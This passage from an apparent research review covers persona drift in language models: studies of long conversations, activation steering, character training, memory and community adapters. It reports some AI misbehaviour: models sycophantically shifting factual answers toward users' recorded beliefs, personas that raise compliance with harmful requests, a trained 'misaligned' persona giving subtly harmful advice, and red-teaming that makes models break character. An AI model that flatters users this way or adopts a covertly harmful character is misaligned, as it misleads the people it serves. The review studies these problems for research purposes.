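Both of those models are several generations old, and a conversation between two chatbots mixes the effect of length with the effect of the partner. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, separated these effects by giving every model the same list of user messages. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and six downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, with 4 to 49 billion weights. They used a system prompt to assign each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat or HAL 9000, and to instruct it to stay in character even if a user asked whether it was an AI.

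Each conversation contained 102 user messages. In one kind of conversation, the user interviewed the character with questions such as where it grew up. In the other, the messages were real requests that people had made to chatbots. Most were for things like recipes and travel plans, but a few asked whether heaven is real or whether women and men should have equal pay. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time.

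They then cut each conversation at ten points, about 11 messages apart, from the start to the end at 102 messages. At each cut they asked the same test questions, one at a time, and discarded each answer before asking the next so that the test didn't become part of the conversation. The questions covered the character's personality and life story, general tasks, tasks with strict format rules, and safe and unsafe requests.

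A separate model judged whether the replies in the conversations fitted the character's background, reflected its personality and values, and stayed in role. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user asked for help with tasks. On a standard personality test, the models moved away from their characters' profiles and closer to the profiles they had without a persona. Answers about the character's life also got worse, at much the same rate whether or not the user asked for help with tasks.

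The wording changed in the same direction. The researchers used software to find combinations of words that distinguished in-character replies from plain ones, such as "Gaston" together with "fights". After the full conversations, it found 41% fewer such combinations than at the start. Phrases typical of the character became rarer and those typical of the plain model, such as "As an AI", became more common, so the models were returning to their defaults rather than just becoming erratic.

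The models drifted even though the instructions were still in the text they were processing. The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which fit within every model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. Task-focused conversations remained more damaging when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens, so content matters as well as length. The model's own earlier replies plausibly contribute, because after a dozen plain recipes, another plain answer is the most likely continuation.

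At first, the models with a persona did worse on general tasks and answered more harmful requests than the same models without one. Both gaps narrowed in the interview conversations as the persona faded. A developer who tracks only helpfulness and safety might therefore see this drift as an improvement, even though a community would regard it as a failure.

The judge's scores seem sound for most of these measures. One of the researchers independently rated 50 of the conversation replies, and 94% of those ratings were within one point of the judge's on a five-point scale. Agreement with the judge on general tasks was barely better than chance, so those results deserve less weight. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, more than 99.99% were shorter than the ones tested.

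Models can also return to their defaults when told to adopt a tone rather than play a theatrical character. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to be either sarcastic or cold (helpful but impersonal, with no expressions of empathy) in 100-turn conversations about finance, medicine, mental health and entertainment. Under both instructions, the models moved back toward their usual manner. A community that prefers restraint to warmth could face the same problem.

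### Values after a chat about chess

In *Stick to your Role!*, the closest test of values, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) examined whether a conversation on an unrelated topic changes the values a persona expresses. They told 21 models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and, in a separate test, 50 real people from different countries and cultural backgrounds. Another copy of the model played a user who opened the conversation on one of five topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the model answered a 40-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure ten basic values, such as tradition, power and benevolence. It answered each item separately so one answer couldn't influence the next.

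Kovač and colleagues ranked the characters on each value after each topic and measured how well the rankings agreed. They call this rank-order stability. One standard formula for the agreement between two rankings of n characters is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a character's two ranks. Suppose that after a chat about grammar, four personas rank on tradition in the order Egyptian, Pole, Japanese, Swede. If a chat about chess makes the first two swap places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.8. If the new order is Japanese, Egyptian, Swede, Pole, Σd² is 10 and r is 0, so the first ranking says nothing about the second.

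The most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored only 0.43 when playing Tolkien characters and 0.50 when playing real people. The same measure was 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from 20 to 28. Switching from grammar to chess therefore reshuffled the characters' values more than years of growing up did for actual people. When the researchers extended the test from five conversation openings to 14, Mixtral scored 0.334 and the smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.215. Agreement was lower among openings with longer first messages.

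The personas held less well in longer conversations. Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, with little change beyond the 35th. Yet each character's own priorities, such as whether it put benevolence above power, stayed about as consistent from topic to topic as before. A further analysis confirmed that the characters were all converging on the same set of priorities, which can explain both results. Checking whether a model gives the same answers every time would miss this failure, because the characters' answers are consistent even as they become more alike.

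Other tasks tested whether the models' behaviour matched their values. In one, characters chose how many coins to give a beggar. Even for Mixtral, the correlation between a character's benevolence score and its generosity was below 0.3. The most stable behaviour was how much time the personas of real people set aside for religious practice, with scores of up to 0.68. Religion was also among the topics where naming a country in a prompt helped most, so it may be an unusually easy case.

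These models date from 2024 or earlier. Later work on long conversations covers much newer models but has mainly measured personality, style and symptoms of a disorder. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, came closer to measuring values. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to each side. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role. When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's pattern, but some moved more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The patterns were identified from the similarity of the texts, which reflects both style and opinion, so they don't show how far the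 models' values shifted.

### Which conversations pull a model away

What happens inside a model when its persona changes? Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity (a long list of numbers) while it answered questions in each role. They did the same for the model's default assistant character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

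v = mean(default assistant) − mean(all roles)

Projecting the model's internal activity h during any reply onto v gives the reply's position, ⟨h, v⟩. A higher number means the model is closer to its default character.

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the default throughout conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user described emotional troubles or asked philosophical questions about the nature of AI. Messages such as requests to write in a specific voice and demands that the model describe its own experience had the same effect. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models close to the default.

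The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So a model's position seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on its position earlier in the conversation. This doesn't fit well with the idea that drift builds up steadily, although each message is also shaped by the conversation before it.

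This result may explain why personas fade faster in task-focused conversations. If each request for a recipe draws a model toward its default assistant character, a model playing a vampire would be pulled that way repeatedly as it answered fifty of them. Lu and colleagues didn't follow assigned personas through long conversations, so the link remains a guess. A grieving person who asks for religious counsel may instead move the model away from the assistant character, but nothing in these findings suggests that the model would move closer to the person's own faith.

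The researchers also found a way to limit drift by correcting the internal activity whenever it falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

For example, if v has length one, the position is 2 and the threshold is 5, the correction adds 3v to bring the position up to 5. It leaves positions above 5 unchanged. On prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour through a persona, the correction cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of general ability. But it holds a model to the developer's default, and a community's persona already tends to drift toward that default. A community would need a similar correction toward its own persona, which Lu and colleagues did not test.

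### Coding sessions and automatic summaries

Some conversations now last for thousands of steps, particularly when a model works as a coding agent that edits files and runs programs. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 such sessions from 29 volunteers. They took snapshots at various points in a session, added a question to the end of each, and discarded the answer, much as in the cut-point method. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh conversation, models tend to reply that they have no preferences, but after a coding session some chose Python.

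A judge model rated each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant). The drift score is the rating after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the rating after the real session, so it excludes the effect of length alone. The main comparison covered 23 models from ten organisations and used 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen models had drift scores of at least 0.30 in absolute value. Among the models tested at all 12 points, scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20, GPT-6 scored close to zero and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them.

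Most of the drift appeared early, and it didn't keep growing. Unrelated coding sessions, or the same session with its parts shuffled, produced about as much drift. This again suggests that the kind of conversation matters more than its length.

When a session grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Across 169 such summaries, the drift score changed by an average of only −0.03, so a community can't count on automatic summaries to restore a persona.

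A short corrective exchange worked much better. The researchers inserted about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to answer a request in one line. Scores rose to near the maximum on almost all the models. However, the reminder nearly gives the model the answer to a question about its favourite language. On other tasks with strict output formats, a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention the persona helped just as much. Restating the instructions also raised the persona scores to the same level. The gains may come from having any fresh instruction near the question, whatever it says about identity.

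The size of the drift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the main judge put the average drift at 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed even on whether it was positive or negative. The ranking of the models varied less between judges. Most models were also reading a session that Claude had written, so some of their drift may be imitation of Claude's style.

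Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to their default, which seems to conflict with these results. They used different models and much shorter conversations. They also measured the models' internal activity during coding, while Ding and colleagues asked the model to set the work aside and talk about itself.

### Repeating the instructions

The obvious remedy for a fading prompt is to send it again. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues) tested how often to resend the prompt and what to write in it, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with high or moderate symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The test covered 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them by the student.

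After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. In some conversations, the software sent a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, and in others it sent the full persona description again. It did this either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. In the last condition, another model compared recent ratings with the first ones and wrote a new instruction about any symptoms that had faded or become too strong.

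| What the model received | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

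The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when the added text could start to have an effect. Every remedy slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Adding text only after signs of drift worked no better overall than adding it on a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more interruptions. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, though the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed high and moderate symptoms separately.

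The repeated text had only a brief effect. Under the fixed schedule, the score rose by 0.8 points on average between ratings when the model had just received the full persona again, and fell by 5.2 points when it had not. The second figure includes the steep fall at the beginning, before any intervention. Sending the text five times instead of three made the scores only slightly smoother. The software deleted the added text after a single reply, so a developer who keeps the instructions next to every new message might get better results.

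Part of the tailored instructions' impressive advantage comes from how the study was set up. The model that wrote them was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could tailor the instructions to the test. The instructions also aimed to keep the student close to its own early behaviour, so if it had started as a caricature, the corrections would have preserved that. Because no real students took part, we don't know how much a person's score would have fallen anyway as the conversation moved between parts of the school day.

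A community could easily copy the fixed schedule, since software can add a page of instructions to a conversation at regular intervals. Tailored correction would take more work, because someone would have to decide which values to monitor and how to recognise them in ordinary advice. The AI judges of cultural fit described earlier were also unreliable for some communities.

### Community values and adapters

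Most of these experiments used fictional characters, simulated students or the default assistant. Kovač and colleagues included real people from different countries, but they measured whether the personas kept their order, not whether their answers matched anyone's actual values. A community's persona could be more durable than a fictional character, because it can speak in much the same tone as the default assistant and differ only in its judgements, so everyday tasks might disrupt it less. But drift would also be harder to notice, because a model can keep greeting people in the customary way long after its advice about marriage has returned to the default.

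There appears to be no published test of a cultural adapter in a long conversation either. An adapter changes the model's weights, so fading attention would not weaken it directly, though the growing conversation could still alter its effect. Training can help models maintain personas more generally. Leins and colleagues cite work by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, who reduced inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding models during training for staying consistent over many turns. The cultural adapters in the earlier sections were not trained this way.

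Researchers could use the cut-point method for the missing experiment. They would take a long conversation of ordinary requests, insert survey questions at each cut, and measure the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the community's. Repeating this with a prompt, an adapter, both and neither would show whether the prompt's shift or the adapter's shrinks faster, and whether the adapted model's answers drift back toward the underlying model's or follow the user.

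## Which shifts survive contrary instructions

Personas fade in long conversations even when nobody tries to remove them, and a user can also tell a model to drop one. A persona set by an adapter might survive such a request better than one set by a prompt, because messages cannot change the adapter's weights, but only experiments can show how much this helps.

### Training a character in three steps

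In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison so far of prompted and trained personas. They tested 11 personas on the instruction-tuned versions of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). None of the personas represents a community, and most are ways of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic or over-apologetic. Three have more to do with values: a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" one that puts the good of humanity first, and a "misaligned" one that gives subtly harmful advice.

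The training has three steps:

1. The researchers write a list of about ten traits in the first person, which they call a constitution. The humorous persona, for example, says it is not afraid to tease people gently.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of user messages with this list in its system prompt. The small model answers the same messages without the list. Preference training then makes the small model more likely to give the in-character answers and less likely to give its own plain ones.
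3. The small model writes about itself and talks to itself in character, and the researchers train it on the results.

Step 2 uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For any answer y, let r(y) be the change in its log-probability since training began. If y⁺ is the in-character answer and y⁻ the plain one, the main penalty uses the same function σ as CoCoA's:

−log σ(0.1 × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

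Before training, both changes are zero and the penalty is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the in-character answer by 5 and lowers that of the plain answer by 5, the penalty falls to 0.31. The model therefore learns to avoid its old manner as well as to adopt the new one, whereas the survey-trained adapters described earlier learned only from the answers they were meant to give.

In step 3, each model responded 1,000 times to each of ten requests, including one for a letter to an earlier version of itself and one for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. In one biography, the nonchalant Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Copies of the same model also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with each other. The system prompt listed the traits while the models generated this text, but the researchers left the list out of the training data, so the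 models had to learn to show the traits without it. Steps 2 and 3 each produced a rank-64 LoRA adapter, and the researchers merged the two.

### Telling the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues compared this training with system prompts and with a third method, activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a direction v for a trait much as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average activity without the trait from the average with it. At every token, software then adds a multiple of v to the activity h at a chosen layer:

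h ← h + αv

A larger steering coefficient α strengthens the trait, a negative one suppresses it, and zero turns steering off. Like an adapter, steering stays active whatever the user types.

In the first test, the models answered 500 user messages in character. They then answered each message again with one of eight instructions added, such as an order not to role-play or a request for a neutral tone. A classifier (a small language model trained on the ordinary in-character answers) predicted which of the 11 personas each new answer came from. If a model had dropped its persona, these predictions should mostly be wrong.

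System prompts were brittle, and the added instructions often made the models respond like a generic assistant again. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training held up best on average across the three models, and the full method did better than preference training alone.

Steering was also hard to adjust. By trial and error, the researchers settled on an α of 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Even then, some answers were garbled. When asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the Llama model steered toward sarcasm replied in capitals and then in one very long hyphenated word. Steering toward a community's outlook would be harder still, because it involves many values at once. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that simple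 steering toward several traits fails because the directions interfere with one another. They instead compute each new direction with the earlier ones already applied.

A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, rated the trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94% of comparisons. It also rated them more coherent than the prompted answers in about 90% of comparisons for Llama and Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the in-character examples for step 2, so its ratings may be biased towards answers that resemble its own.

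The wording of the eight instructions complicates the main result. Only three plainly call for a neutral answer or a standard assistant's answer. The other five call for whatever is natural or normal for the model, or feels most like it. After training, sarcasm arguably is natural for the sarcastic model, so it can stay sarcastic while following the instruction. A prompted model's persona comes from text that the new instruction tells it to disregard. The test is therefore good evidence that training changes a model's default behaviour, which is what Maiya and colleagues set out to show. It is weaker evidence that a trained model will keep its persona when a user clearly wants something else, and none of the instructions called for a rival point of view.

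The classifier adds some uncertainty because it has to choose one of the 11 personas, with no option for a plain answer. It can therefore detect that some trace of a persona remains, but not how strong the trace is. Sarcasm and rhyme also show in almost any sentence, while a community's view of divorce shows only when the subject comes up. The test also uses only eight fixed instructions. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that fixed tests miss rare failures, so they search instead for whole categories of ordinary questions that make a model break character.

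### Continuing from an out-of-character reply

In the second test, the original model wrote the first reply, so the conversation began in an ordinary assistant's style. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. The scores are the classifier's F1 (1 is perfect), averaged over the personas.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
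| Full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on the model's own reflections clearly helped it return to character. But the test compared two training recipes and included no prompted or steered model, so it can't show that training works better than prompting for this purpose. It also covered only one further turn.

An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why a plain first reply is an obstacle. When researchers altered the internal activity stored for Qwen 3 32B's own earlier replies in a conversation, without changing the text, the persona in its next reply shifted. This preliminary result implies that a model partly rebuilds its persona from what it has already said. If so, fifty plain replies might be much harder to overcome than one.

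### Asking for the opposite personality

In an older study, *Extroversion or Introversion?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct contradiction. They gave three chat models personalities from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types using four pairs of opposite traits, such as extroversion and introversion. They used prompts and several kinds of training, including LoRA adapters trained on 2,500 questions and answers per trait. The models then filled in a 200-item questionnaire. In most comparisons, prompts moved the scores further than training did.

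Next, each model received a user message with instructions to take on the opposite personality. These are the results for Qwen-chat-7B. The shift is the average change, in percentage points, toward the four traits of the assigned type.

| Method | Average shift | Assigned type reached | Opposite type reached after the reversed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.2 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
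| Prompt in the user's message | 13.6 | 12 of 16 | not tested |
| Adapter | 12.9 | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Adapter and system prompt | 14.7 | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The adapter resisted the reversal far better than the system prompt did, but this may be partly because of where the instructions were placed. The reversal came in the user's message, where instructions affected this model much more than the same instructions did in the system prompt. The system prompt also had little effect even before the reversal.

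When Chen and colleagues assigned single traits instead of whole types, the reversed instruction still produced the opposite trait in four of eight cases even with an adapter. It did so in seven cases with a system prompt and in one with both together. A community could easily use both, but Qwen-chat-7B is several generations old, and the test was only a questionnaire.

### Tests from 2026

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 conference paper, tested trained personas against contrary prompts. The researchers took three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, and gave each a loving, sarcastic or misaligned system prompt, for nine combinations in all. Language models judged how well each combination's answers to moral dilemmas fitted each character's list of traits.

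To separate the two influences, the researchers compared the average scores for each trained character and for each prompt:

share due to training = S(training) / (S(training) + S(prompt))

S is the sum of the squared differences between those averages and the overall average. For example, if the three trained characters average 100, 0 and −100 points and the three prompts average 20, 0 and −20, S is 20,000 for training and 800 for prompts, so training accounts for 96% of the total.

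Across all three lists, training accounted for 78.5% and the prompt for 21.5%. On the loving list, training accounted for 95.2%, and no prompt did much to change how loving a model's answers were. On the misaligned list, training accounted for only 42.6%, and a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned character. These percentages are only a rough guide because the formula leaves out effects that depend on a particular pairing of character and prompt.

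The researchers find this reassuring for safety, and suggest that the model's earlier training makes kindness persist and malice easy to remove. The same asymmetry could be a problem for a community whose values conflict with the developers', because those values might survive contrary instructions less well than values close to the developers' own. Earlier training persisted in a similar way in the content-moderation experiments on "alignment inertia". Nobody seems to have tested whether a real community's values follow this pattern.

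The closest thing to a replication is *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a less formal account by a developer who rebuilt the method. It reports that prompts designed to break the character succeeded in 65% of attempts before training and 35% after. The comparison is with an untrained model, not a prompted one, and a 35% failure rate is still high.

A May 2026 post, *character trained models can struggle to generalise*, retested the adapters that Maiya and colleagues had released. In ordinary chat, with no instruction to drop the role, the same classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94. When the models worked as agents, calling software tools and then sending an email, the classifier scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on the text of the emails, where guessing would score about 0.09. A follow-up attributed most of the drop to the agent setting and some to the email format. So a persona can weaken substantially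 when the task changes, even if nobody tells the model to drop it.

Maiya and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion weights. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a related method on four newer models with 9 to 31 billion weights. Their trait is also a way of making decisions rather than a style of speech. The model should prefer a guaranteed $40 to a coin flip for $100, but still accept clearly favourable bets. All four models complied when the prompt included the list of traits. After training, the two Gemma models did nearly as well without the list as their prompted versions, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. Model family mattered more than size, which fits a remark in Interconnects, the newsletter of Maiya's co-author Nathan Lambert, that Qwen's personality is harder to change. Dhoot and colleagues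 did not test contrary instructions, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage of training over prompting persists in larger models.

Prompts could also become more robust, because developers can train a model to keep to whatever character the prompt describes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the share of character instructions a commercial chat model violated fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions, in conversations where testers mildly provoked it. A community's prompt might hold much better on such a model than on the small ones that Maiya and colleagues used.

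### When a user has good reason to ask

In these experiments, a shift that resists contrary instructions counts as a success, but a person who asks for a neutral tone usually wants one. Suppose a parish runs an assistant that answers from a Catholic point of view. A parishioner about to marry into a Hindu family might ask how her future in-laws see the wedding, and a teenager with doubts might want to hear the case against a teaching. An assistant that could only repeat the parish's view would not give either of them what they asked for.

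The parish also has good reason to want stability. If one sentence from a user brings back the developers' default, the assistant represents the parish only until somebody objects. Two parishioners could get different accounts of the same teaching because one argued longer, and either could conclude that the Church had changed its position.

Much of this conflict disappears if the assistant can describe a view without adopting it, as a Catholic priest can explain Hindu marriage customs and remain a Catholic. None of the experiments on trained characters measured whether a model could still explain an opposing view fairly when asked. It also helps if the assistant can tell a good reason from mere insistence. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tries to test this using what a model has learned about its user, and the same design would suit a community's values. Each conversation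 first establishes some facts about the user, then adds passing moods and ambiguous remarks, and finally applies pressure. The model should keep well-supported facts without treating them as fixed, and ask when the evidence is unclear.

Training can also make a model too resistant to contrary instructions. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) presents a method for making a chosen persona hard to bring out, even with a system prompt requesting it. This could be useful against a malicious persona, but if a community used it against a rival's outlook, its members might be unable to get a fair account of the rival's beliefs from the model.

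Disclosure matters as much as flexibility. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the examples for *Open Character Training* under instructions not to reveal its traits or add disclaimers, on the grounds that these would be jarring. That makes sense for a sarcastic chatbot, but an assistant trained the same way on a community's values might answer a request for neutral advice with the community's view without saying whose it is. A community could avoid this by including training examples in which the assistant says whom it speaks for.

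Users also need a way to turn off the persona without having to persuade the model. The software could offer a button that switches to the underlying model, provided the operator has kept an unmerged copy. The persona could then hold up against contrary instructions within a conversation, and users could still turn it off.

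## What carries over to new sessions and updated models

A new session starts without the earlier conversation, which removes any drift and any arguments a user made against the community's view. Given the same weights and text, the model computes the same probabilities for its next answer, apart from small rounding differences, so a shift can disappear between sessions only if the text or the weights have changed. Three things can carry a shift over, and each depends on software doing something when the session starts.

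| What carries over | What must happen at the start | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A stored prompt | The software places the community's instructions before the first message | The software leaves the instructions out or cuts them short, or the provider changes the model |
| Remembered facts about the user | The software adds notes from earlier conversations to the prompt | The notes are wrong, out of date or irrelevant to the question |
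| An adapter | The server loads the file, unless somebody has merged it into the weights | The server loads no adapter, the wrong one, or one that doesn't fit the model |

### The same prompt in a fresh session

Replies to an identical prompt vary because software draws each token at random. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that chance alone produces noticeable differences between otherwise identical runs. A single measurement of a shift may therefore be misleading.

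There appears to be no published study that follows one community's shift through repeated fresh sessions or over several months. The nearest test of repeated sessions is in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which put a survey to the same 30 simulated respondents 20 times per model, in independent calls. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

ICC = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance between repeats)

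A score of 1 means that each respondent gets the same result every time. The 31 models scored between 0.52 (DeepSeek 3.2) and 0.93 (GPT-5.4 and three others), with a median of 0.87. Twenty-three scored at least 0.78, the published figure for people who take the survey twice. Most current models can evidently play the same person consistently across sessions, though the portrayal may be consistently inaccurate.

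Over months, the larger risk is that the provider changes the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists unannounced model updates among the reasons an unchanged prompt can produce different answers. It recommends repeating the whole questionnaire in independent sessions, even when the software always picks the most likely token.

The little evidence on changes over time is mixed. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes researchers giving GPT-3.5-Turbo a personality test twice, two weeks and one model update apart, and finding no significant change in the average scores. But *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers to the same prompt varied considerably over time. A community that runs a downloadable model can avoid unannounced updates by keeping its own copy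 of the weights.

### Facts remembered about one person

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots with a memory usually work. Software extracts facts about the user, such as "the user is vegetarian", either after each message or at the end of the session, and inserts them into the system prompt of later conversations. These notes are another kind of stored prompt, but a program writes them and they are about one person.

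Such notes are a weak substitute for a statement of the community's values. If the memory records only that somebody is a Sikh, the model has to guess that person's values. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, telling a model which country the user came from hardly brought its answers closer to that country's.

Remembered facts can also affect answers they shouldn't. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases of "cross-domain leakage", where a memory influences an answer on an unrelated topic, and 200 cases of sycophancy, where a model shifts a factual answer toward the user's recorded beliefs. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But each combination also had to cause failures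 in models outside the search, and people checked each one for realism.

Another 100 cases tested whether models used memories when they were relevant. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage and sycophancy, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories. A community's prompt also has to be applied selectively, because the community's values are supposed to affect advice about marriage and perhaps about money, but probably not an answer about the date of a battle.

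The notes themselves may be faulty. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, counts a stored preference as an error if the software has made it too general (turning "sushi" into "Asian food"), replaced it with something else or dropped the details that identify it. A religious rule could easily be distorted in the same way. "Fasts during Lent, except when ill" might become "fasts", which could lead to bad advice when the person is ill.

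A passing remark can also overwrite a well-supported fact. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* studies this problem for individual users' preferences and presents a system, CORE, that decides whether each new remark should change the record. For each possible value v of a preference, CORE updates its degree of belief b(v) by

new b(v) ∝ old b(v) × exp(g × Δ(v))

Δ(v) measures how strongly the latest message supports v, and g, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message counts. Suppose the system assigns a 90% probability to a user being vegetarian, which is odds of 9 to 1. The user then makes three casual remarks that suggest the opposite, each with a Δ of −1. If g is always 1, the odds fall to 9 × e⁻³, or about 0.45 to 1, so the system now rates the user as more likely than not to eat meat. CORE sets g to 0 when a remark is temporary, ambiguous or in unresolved conflict with the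 record, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

Without this control over updates, the share of unsupported changes that the system accepted rose from 11.3% to 22.9%. CORE accepted more unsupported changes when the pressure came before the user had stated any clear preference (20.9%) than when it came afterwards (11.6%). However, the conversations averaged only 13 turns, and the test doesn't cover mistakes in summaries passed between sessions. A mistaken note could do more damage across sessions because the software would supply it again each time. A community can protect its own instructions by keeping them in a separate text that no user's conversation can edit.

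Memory can also be stored as parameters instead of text, as *RPMem* (2026) does for individual users. On one test of memory across sessions, it raised the accuracy of five models by 6 to 20 percentage points over supplying either the full history or no history, whichever scored higher. But users can read and correct text much more easily than parameters.

### Who chooses the community's component

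A service for several communities needs a way to select the prompt or adapter for each session. A parish that runs its own assistant can fix the choice in advance. On a shared service, the user might choose from a menu, or software might select one, as CuMA's router does based on the user's profile.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that keeps the communities outside the large model altogether. It trains small "community models", each a copy of Mistral 7B with a LoRA adapter, on texts from different communities. The small models write comments on a user's question, and the large model uses these comments in one of three ways:

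- In Overton mode, named after the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable, the large model summarises the comments of all the communities.
- In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best reflects an attribute stated in the request, such as a religion or political party, and bases its answer on that comment.
- In distributional mode, it works out a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment, and the software averages them.

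The average in distributional mode is

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where dᵢ is the answer distribution based on community i's comment and wᵢ is that community's share of the population. If communities with shares of 60% and 40% say yes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the combined answer is yes with probability 0.62. This suits a pollster, but a religious minority with a 2% share would hardly affect the result. In this mode, whoever sets the weights decides how much each community counts.

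The original six community models were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, mostly American. The researchers then added a model trained on descriptions of Asian culture, without retraining the large model. The distance between the system's answers and survey answers from Japan and India fell by an average of 5.2%. Adding an African model instead reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for unrelated communities stayed about as good as before. The gains were modest, perhaps partly because one model had to represent a whole continent.

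A community that adds its own model also depends on the large model to include its views in the answer. In Overton mode, only 51% of the community models' comments appeared in the final answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences came from none of those comments. But because the small models' output is text, they can work with different large models. The researchers tested them with six, including ChatGPT, whose weights are private.

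Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, instead switch between adapters on one model. For each culture, their system, CultureManager, searches the web for material relevant to a task, and GPT-4o turns the results into about 1,000 labelled examples. The system then trains an adapter for that culture on these examples. For each incoming text, it prompts the underlying model to name the culture the text is most relevant to and loads the matching adapter. If the answer is "Others", it loads none.

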